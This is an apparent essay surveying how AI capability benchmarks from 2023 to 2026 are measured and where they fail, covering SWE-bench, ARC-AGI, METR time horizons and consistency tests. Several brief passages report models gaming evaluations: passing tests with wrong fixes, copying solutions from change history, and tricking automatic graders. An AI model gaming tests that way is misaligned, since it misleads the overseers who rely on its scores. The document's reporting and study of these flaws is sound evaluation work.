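GPT-4 could not explore the code itself, so a keyword search chose files for it. With room for 27,000 tokens, this kind of search missed every relevant file in almost half of the problems. Only 27% of GPT-4's answers were in a form that a computer could apply to the code. But the search was not the main obstacle, because GPT-4 still solved only 3.4% of the problems when it was given the right files, cut down to the lines around the true fix.

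By 2024 researchers had connected GPT-4 to SWE-agent, a program that lets a model open files, edit them and run the code, and GPT-4's score rose to 12.47%. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports that in about a third of those successes the fault report already contained the solution, and in others the fix was wrong or incomplete but still passed the tests. Counting only sound fixes lowered the score to 5.49%, which was still much higher than GPT-4's score without tools.

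The rest of the improvement came with newer models. When code has tests, they can check whether a repair works, so companies can train models directly on repairing code, and agents can test and correct their own fixes. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much each change contributed. The software around the model still matters somewhat. In February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, while the best score Stanford HAI lists for models using the same simple agent program was 76.8%.

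### A score above the ceiling

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original test contained unfair problems. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. In February 2026 the company abandoned SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

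Most of the flaws were in the tests. One problem involved changing a program that draws diagrams of code so that it took account of type labels. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the instructions, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another case the instructions described one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

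A model that solved every problem except the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95%, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones, which OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A strong model may have become good at guessing what the original programmers would have done. It may also have seen their work.

OpenAI has evidence that models had seen some of the problems before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model named the setting and suggested, correctly, that it might date from version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, to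 see what they could recall. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or instructions. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than one problem's identification number, produced the rule that the programmer had changed and the line numbers of the change.

This is a serious problem when comparing two models that score 93% and 95%, but it matters less for the comparison with GPT-4. Fable 5 failed at most 25 of the 500 problems, so even if it passed all 82 flawed ones, it passed at least 393 of the other 418. Flawed tests therefore cannot have produced its high score. Memorization could have produced part of it, and OpenAI's audit gives no estimate of how much.

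OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's post *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The recommendation lasted less than five months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. An independent programmer who checked the whole set estimated in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15% to 24% were unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the software's change history. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, again more than the sound tasks alone would allow if OpenAI's estimate is right.

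Testing models on code that has never been public is the best protection against their relying on memory. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests them on private code licensed from working businesses, using problems like those the businesses' engineers handle, such as correcting bills and moving customers between systems. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in September with 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, and they may be harder than those in SWE-bench, so the gap between 95% and 38.8% does not measure cheating. But the lower score is a better guide to what a company should expect when it gives a model unfamiliar code and a difficult job. It is also a large advance on GPT-4, which in 2023 could rarely fix a fault even when shown the right lines of code.

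Ganhotra (2026), a software researcher, argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. Faulty benchmarks are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks Epoch AI recently reviewed, one passed, three were flawed and four had too little published information to judge.

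Some reports of errors in tests need checking too. Stanford HAI gives an error rate of 42% for the questions in GSM-8K, the grade-school mathematics test on which GPT-4 scored 92%. It is very unlikely that both figures apply to the whole test. The chart's label, "Precision@50", suggests that the 42% applies only to the 50 questions that an automatic check marked as most suspicious.

### What happened to the grid puzzles

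ARC-AGI-1 is a purer test of reasoning than SWE-bench because it needs no specialist knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of before-and-after grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The essay *Current Limitations of LLMs* (July 2026) gives an example where the rule is to add one coloured cell to each shape to make it a square. The benchmark appeared in 2019, and for five years language models did badly at puzzles that most people find easy.

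OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored far higher in December 2024, but it used an enormous amount of computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation reported 75.7% for a standard run and 87.5% for one that used about 170 times as much. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the foundation disclosed it at the time, but it means the jump from 5% did not come from better general reasoning alone.

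Harder versions of ARC-AGI followed. On ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026, according to Stanford HAI. ARC-AGI-3 has the model play small games it has never seen and measures how efficiently it learns the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5's run cost about $20,700.

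Readers of *Current Limitations of LLMs* argued about what this history means. One commenter thought that once a test becomes important to forecasters, companies train their models for it, and the score is then no longer evidence of anything else. Like Mitchell, the commenter thought a high score is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person. The commenter compared the solved benchmarks to tiny islands in an ocean of tasks that people can do, and thought it significant that a fairly small change from one version to the next hurt the models' performance.

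The essay's author replied that the third version is not a small change, since playing an unfamiliar game requires skills that solving a still puzzle does not. The author also thought that models learn whole categories of task rather than single tests, and that there may be only a few dozen of them. If training had been as narrow as the commenter believed, a model might have learned to write prose but not poetry. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores fits the author's view better than the commenter's, but the companies could have trained for that test too, so the scores alone don't show who is right.

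### Old failures without written reasoning

Reasoning models might still have some of GPT-4's weaknesses but get around them by writing out their steps, just as a person who cannot multiply large numbers in their head can do it on paper. The September test of GPT-6 Astra measured how the model did without written steps. The testers gave it 37 benchmarks from *Think Fast*, an earlier paper on the same subject, instructed it to begin its reply with the final answer, and checked that it produced no hidden reasoning.

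Two of the benchmarks resemble well-known failures of 2023. In a false-belief story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. Early in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that trivial changes to these stories, such as making a container transparent, caused GPT-3.5 to answer incorrectly. In the lookup task, the model has to find one item, use it to find the next, and continue for up to ten steps. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April.

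| Task, answered at once | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories | 59% | 99% |
| Lookups in several steps | 63% | 100% |
| Questions about causes | 44% | 100% |
| Grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| Grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 64% | 89% |
| Programming contest problems (Codeforces) | 54% | 79% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
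| KenKen (number puzzles with sums) | 3% | 15% |

The left-hand column shows that a frontier model from the spring of 2026 still got two out of five false-belief stories wrong when it had to answer at once. Written reasoning had hidden this weakness in earlier results. In the right-hand column, most of the weakness is gone. Astra scored 89% on GPQA without written reasoning, slightly above the 87.7% with which o3 first passed the experts in 2024 using it. Astra also solved nearly four-fifths of a set of problems from Codeforces, where GPT-4 had ranked near the bottom, without any working.

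The failures on the puzzles at the bottom of the table are understandable. Sudoku and KenKen usually require a solver to try a number, follow the consequences and go back if it doesn't work, which is hard to do without writing anything down. Few people could do it in their heads either, so these failures match what people find hard more closely than GPT-4's did.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also tested the effect of adding a count, "1, 2, 3" and so on, after each question. With 500 numbers, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose about 12 percentage points from 77%. The count contains nothing useful, so each additional token probably gives the model more room for hidden calculation. But on one set of strategy questions with numerical answers, a count of only ten numbers lowered the score by about 14 points.

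Astra had one attempt per question while GPT-5.5 had eight, and Astra's instructions were more forceful, but the testers doubt that either difference mattered much. A more important problem is that most of the benchmarks are public, so Astra could have reached its 99% on the false-belief stories by training on very similar ones. But it improved or held level on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 points, and it seems unlikely that a company trained it for so many different tasks one at a time.

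### New problems and disguised ones

Kruer predicted that models will stumble when a familiar task changes slightly. Tests that use new or altered problems are the best check on this prediction, and their results are mixed.

Models have had the least trouble with new problems in contest mathematics. Organisers write fresh questions every year, and a project called MathArena runs models on them soon after each contest, so the models have had little chance to see the answers. At the end of 2025, Stanford HAI still described models as well below the best people at writing full proofs, even though they were excellent at getting answers. GPT-5.2 scored 35.7% on one set of proof problems, and only a specialised system did very well. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had almost perfect marks on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which consists entirely of proofs. That result did not come from memorising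 answers, although years of similar problems must have helped.

Video games offer a second comparison. Slay the Spire is a difficult card game that is nearly ten years old, and the internet is full of advice about it. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish it to winning more than 90% of games at the basic level. Epoch AI's researchers suspected that the advice explained some of this success, so they also used the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest level, Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel, where the best human players win about 95%. The sequel's hardest level is easier, so Astra isn't necessarily better at the new game, but its skill clearly did not depend on old strategy guides alone.

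Results on disguised planning problems are less encouraging. Testers take a block-stacking problem and replace meaningful words such as "pick up" and "stack" with arbitrary terms, leaving the rules unchanged. This makes no difference to the planning program LAMA, which uses only the rules. In 2023, GPT-4 could solve almost none of the disguised problems. In the 2025 results that Stanford HAI reproduces, the disguise cut GPT-5's total over the eight kinds of problem from 205 to 152, and its block-stacking score from 21 to 12. DeepSeek R1's total fell from 157 to 93.

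When the problems were disguised, GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes, whereas GPT-4 had lost nearly all of them. Google's Gemini lost very little overall, and its block-stacking score was higher with the disguise (28) than without it (21). Kruer is right that changing a problem's surface can still lower performance, but by 2025 the drop was partial and depended on the model. These results are also old for this field, since GPT-5 came out more than a year before Astra. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-2 without reasoning makes it risky to assume that the same weakness remains.

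Mollick's claim fits most of the failures of 2023 better than Mitchell's does. The strongest models pass the original tests, and in mathematics they pass new ones that are much harder. Mitchell's claim holds up better on altered or unfamiliar tasks, such as working with private code, playing games that are new to the models, and solving disguised planning problems.

### Proofs, and a case nobody has repeated

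Some of the clearest progress is in research mathematics, which nobody expected GPT-4 to attempt. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take mathematicians days, scores rose from near zero in 2024 to 31.3% by the end of 2025. Results in 2026 include the Navier–Stokes solution that Kruer wrote about. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing.

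The same models also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the mathematics was not new. Formalising the proof means writing out every step, including those mathematicians normally leave to the reader, in a language that a program can check. Success does not depend on guessing a hidden function name, and a merely plausible argument would fail the check. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of progress than another two points on SWE-bench, though only for work that a computer can check.

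Nobody appears to have published a rerun with a newer model of the Kleding case, on which BCG's consultants did worse with GPT-4. A rerun would need only one spreadsheet and one file of interviews, and no consultants. But the published study explains how the spreadsheet is misleading, and a recent model may have been trained on it. A fair test would need a new company and a different remark in the interviews that overrides a different set of figures.

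## How long a task models can finish on their own

Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer show how much they improve. Scores on different tests are also hard to combine, since nobody can say whether rising from 1% to 95% on software repairs is more progress than rising from 5% to 92% on grid puzzles. To get around both problems, the nonprofit METR proposed in 2025 to compare models by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it.

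METR chose task length as its measure because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, as it explained in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). If that is right, tasks that take people longer should also be harder for models, and one scale can cover both a two-minute lookup and a two-day programming job.

### How METR works out a time horizon

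METR starts by timing professionals it hires from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and work as fast as they can. People make about four attempts at a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For successful attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

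The model then attempts every task six times without human help. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and METR's staff look for attempts in which the model tricked the program.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, write it this way in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*:

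ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes, in minutes. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, every doubling of that time counts the same, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2 to the power (α − 1.39)/β. Take an imaginary model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.7. Its 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The whole curve looks like this:

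| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 20% |
| 17 hours | 6% |

A horizon of 64 minutes refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they finish. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

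The human times also come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

### From minutes to a working week

*Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 revision that expanded METR's task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The table uses the revised set throughout.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
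|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

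The Opus 4.6 figures are the ones Cotra gave in March. METR had first published a figure of 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. When METR measured an early version of Mythos Preview, only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and it added a notice to its chart that measurements above that length were unreliable.

METR needed longer tasks, and in November it published an update that included them, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult. According to The Information's summary of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly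 every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown nearly 700-fold since GPT-4. That is a little over nine doublings in three and a half years, or one every four and a half months on average. The 700-fold figure is rough because it combines results from two sets of tasks.

In METR's original data, which ran from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In the revised data, it doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written soon after the revision, predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so once this training made up a large share of the total.

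The November figures show no such slowdown yet. If task length had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from 5.3 hours with Opus 4.5 to only about 14 hours by September 2026, when Astra was already available.

### Why the longest readings are the weakest

Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. Most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the others. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks in the whole set had an expert's estimate instead of a valid timing, for instance because too few people had succeeded.

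The problem is worse for strong models, which may fail only a handful of tasks, because estimating where success drops to 50% requires a good number of failures. That is why the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower end. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

A few tasks can have a large effect even in the middle of the range. For much of 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours. It solved none of the six or so that took two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests, so the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been wary of training the model to break into computers. If so, the model's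 failures on the longer tasks were partly due to their subject rather than their length.

METR had published descriptions of these tasks, so a company could raise a model's horizon by training it on similar ones. The post contains no accusation that anyone did this on purpose. But companies have commercial reasons to train models in cybersecurity and machine learning, so the horizon may rise faster than ability in areas they neglect.

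The January revision showed how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, mostly because of the changed tasks and chance variation between runs. As a result, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

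### What a doubling is worth

Nguyen and Fithian examined the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They refitted METR's data on 26 models with a curve that could bend. The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

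GPT-4's 3.5 minutes is near the bottom of the flat stretch. About three of the nine doublings since GPT-4 took models across that stretch, so those three probably represent less progress than the six that followed. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be other flat or steep stretches among longer tasks.

A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of the tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%. On METR's chart at the time, that gave Opus 4.5 roughly twice GPT-5's time horizon and three times o3's. Progress that year could have looked slow to someone who saw only the percentages.

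Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of ability, in the way that a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. The time horizon is still useful, because hours of human work matter to employers whatever they mean for intelligence. But exponential growth in the length of tasks models can finish doesn't mean their intelligence has grown exponentially.

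### How well the trend holds up

*How to game the METR plot* reproduces the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy, without using data on which tasks the model solved. This raises the suspicion that the curve-fitting method produced the trend by itself. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments with a different and deliberately silly curve that also gave exponential growth. The employee attributed this to METR's task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rising at a steady rate. Longer tasks are also fairly consistently harder for models, which makes it reasonable to summarize a model's results in one number.

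I find the reply convincing about the curve, but it leaves the worry about the tasks.

A co-author of METR's original paper agreed in the same thread that the limited number and choice of tasks are among the main reasons people overrate or misread the measure.

Errors in the human times affect the individual horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks where METR had only an estimate of the human time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that people often fail are harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons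 by a factor of 2.3.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and the result almost matched METR's chart. The chart therefore seems to track a real skill at software tasks, even where its times in minutes are misleading.

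None of these corrections comes close to cancelling the progress since 2023. Even if GPT-4's horizon was really 30 minutes, at the far end of the flat stretch, and today's estimate of a working week is 2.3 times too high, the horizon would still have grown about 35-fold.

Growth looks slower at an 80% success rate than at 50%. By METR's figures, the 80% horizon grew about 100-fold, from 37 seconds for GPT-4 to 63 minutes for Opus 4.6 when METR first measured it in February 2026. The 50% horizon grew about 250-fold, to 14.5 hours. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* suspected that noise had inflated the newest 50% figures, and one reported that some METR staff agreed. METR's results page describes the two trends as very similar, which fits the earlier models better.

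### Many benchmarks on one scale

METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a broader measure is a useful check. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which it presents in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Its method resembles METR's curve, but with an estimated difficulty in place of human time. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The model's expected score is then

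1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

The index can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. GPT-4 would get almost nothing right on the hardest benchmarks of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra would get almost everything right on the easy ones of 2023. Models released between them took some of each, and their scores make it possible to place all the models on one scale. But the index has no everyday unit, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so five points on it are harder to picture than a task that takes five hours.

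Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate scores in two subjects for three models from the second half of 2026.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | Below 170 | Not given |

Astra's mathematics score was a record, but its overall lead would have misled a company choosing a model to write software. According to Hong, the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top of the index.

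*METR Time Horizons* found that progress on the index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, which makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the acceleration. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions against generalizing from this result. The three measures on which it found a speed-up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training and a computer can easily check the answer. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, though it had too little early data to be confident.

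Progress may have accelerated further since late 2025. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, on the company's own version of the index. The range for the speed-up in capabilities is wide, at about 1.3 to 3 times, and the estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

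### Work that the scales leave out

METR rejects the reading of its chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, though people often post it to suggest this, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. These findings are consistent with the weaker results on judgement tasks that Newsroom America reported and the much shorter time horizons that Naam cites from inside OpenAI and Google.

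A single time horizon per model also doesn't show which tasks the model fails at, and two models with the same horizon may fail at quite different ones. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model that can finish a week-long programming task might still fail at a task in another field that takes a person ten minutes.

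## Whether models get easy tasks right every time

METR's usual 50% success threshold suits a week-long programming job, where one success in two attempts may still save a lot of work. But a company that has a model read the totals off thousands of invoices needs a success rate close to 100% on that easy work. A model could still fall short of that even if it does far harder things than GPT-4 did.

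### One attempt, any attempt and every attempt

Researchers use three measures to separate what a model can do from what it does dependably. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is pass@1. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed is pass^k. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened on the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

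pass^k = *p*^*k*

These formulas assume that errors occur at random. A model might instead always fail on the same 3% of questions and never on the rest, in which case repeating the questions would not change the results. The table compares the two cases for a model that gets 97% of its answers right.

| Measure | Errors at random | Same 3% of questions always fail |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 97% | 97% |
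| pass@4 | 99.9999% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 88.5% | 97% |

Real models fall between the two columns, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. A company can reduce random errors by asking the model each question three times and taking the majority answer, which would raise accuracy from 97% to 99.7%. Voting doesn't correct an error the model makes every time, but a company that finds one in testing can give that kind of question to a person.

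### An exam made of easy questions

Few benchmarks for frontier models measure consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that does. A team mostly from Google DeepMind released it on 24 November. Its name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

The team began with social media posts showing elementary mistakes by newly released models. The mistakes fell into five areas: logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions that rest on a false premise. A trial set of 500 prompts showed that these areas were too broad, because one prompt often needed several skills. The team therefore split the areas into 23 single skills and wrote new questions for each.

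Each question had to pass two filters. In May and June 2026, five models attempted every candidate question four times, and the team kept only those that any model got wrong at least once. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Reviewers then checked that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it with common sense or their eyes, and that a failure would look absurd in so capable a model, which the paper calls "Shock Value".

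Of the questions written, 321 passed. The finished exam uses 136 of these as "seeds" and adds three variants of each, making 544 prompts that cover 20 skills. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family of prompts consists of a seed and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The models could not search the web or run code. Under the strictest measure, family pass^4, a model attempts each of the four prompts four times and gets credit for the family only if all 16 answers are right.

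The team ran each prompt six times. A common way to estimate from six runs how often four attempts would all be correct is to calculate the share of the 15 possible sets of four runs that contain no error. One wrong run leaves only five such sets, which lowers the prompt's score by two-thirds.

### What the scores show about consistency

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and each solved every family at least once. Their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All 18 models scored lower on this measure than on solving each family at least once, by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

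Part of this drop would occur even if errors were random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The top five models did much better than that, so their errors cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader, was right on 97.8% of single attempts, which means about 72 wrong answers in some 3,260 runs. If those errors were random, about 30% of the families would have had at least one wrong answer. Only 7.6% did, so most of Astra's errors must come from around a dozen families, in which it was wrong perhaps a quarter of the time.

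Consistent failures on the same prompts can't explain the whole shortfall either. If a model always failed on the same 3% of prompts, and no two of them belonged to the same family, it would lose 12% of families and score 88%. The average of 85.8% is a little lower, so at least some answers must have changed from one attempt to the next. But most of the shortfall could still come from repeated failures on particular variants. Family pass^4 combines the two kinds of error, and a company choosing between voting and testing would need to know how much each contributes.

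General ability is a poor guide to consistency on easy questions, even among the best models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra share the top of Epoch AI's capability index, but according to Faisal, Fable scored 73.7% on family pass^4, almost 19 points behind Astra. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Fable 5.2 made at least one error in roughly a quarter of these families. That is hard to reconcile with what Mollick wrote after trying the same model, that the remaining gaps were no longer about simple errors. But Mollick's trials involved mostly text and code, and the model had tools. A model that can run code can crop and enlarge a photograph. Kelly and colleagues deliberately excluded tools so that the results would reflect the model alone, and the same model may do better in a product with good tools.

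### Why most of the errors are visual

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%.

The 73% overstates the weakness with pictures, because 316 of the 544 prompts include one. Those prompts would have produced 58% of the errors even if pictures caused no extra trouble. Allowing for this, a prompt with a picture was still about twice as likely as a text prompt to get a wrong answer, which is a clear weakness.

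Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols, probably because a model converts a photograph into numbers before it writes anything. If those numbers don't clearly show which mug is steaming, the written reasoning starts from a false premise, and further steps build on it. With a text question, the model can reread the exact wording at any point and catch a mistake.

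Other tests support this account. In *MM-OptBench* (2026), models get a planning problem with some of its data in pictures and have to write a program that finds the best plan. Misreading the data accounted for 82% of GPT-5.4's failures. Two weaker Qwen models more often went wrong after reading the data correctly, which accounted for over 40% of their failures. So as models get better at reasoning, misreading accounts for more of their remaining failures. But supplying the correct data raised success to only 51.7%, so misreading was not the only obstacle. *Seeing Is Solving*, a study of school mathematics, cites similar evidence that many apparent failures to reason about a diagram start with misreading it.

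Extra reasoning can have very different effects on text failures. One popular trick question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a newsletter writer put the question to OpenAI's models in the spring of 2026. All of them gave the wrong answer with reasoning switched off, and all except GPT-5.4 gave the right one with it on. This is only one question, but it shows that the reasoning setting can matter more than the choice among a company's models.

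### Reading a clock

Reading analogue clocks is the best-known example of a visual task that children can do but frontier models often get wrong. Stanford HAI noted in its 2026 survey that a Google model had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on the ClockBench test read 50.1% of clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people.

Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 clock faces. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model first has to decide whether the hands show a possible time. If they do, it reports the time and answers further questions that involve adding minutes, turning a hand through an angle or converting to another time zone. Safar keeps the full set private, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, so companies cannot easily train on it.

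*AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the scores at launch and a year later. The table adds the two in between.

| Date | Best model's score | People |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| 2026 AI Index | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | 90.7% |

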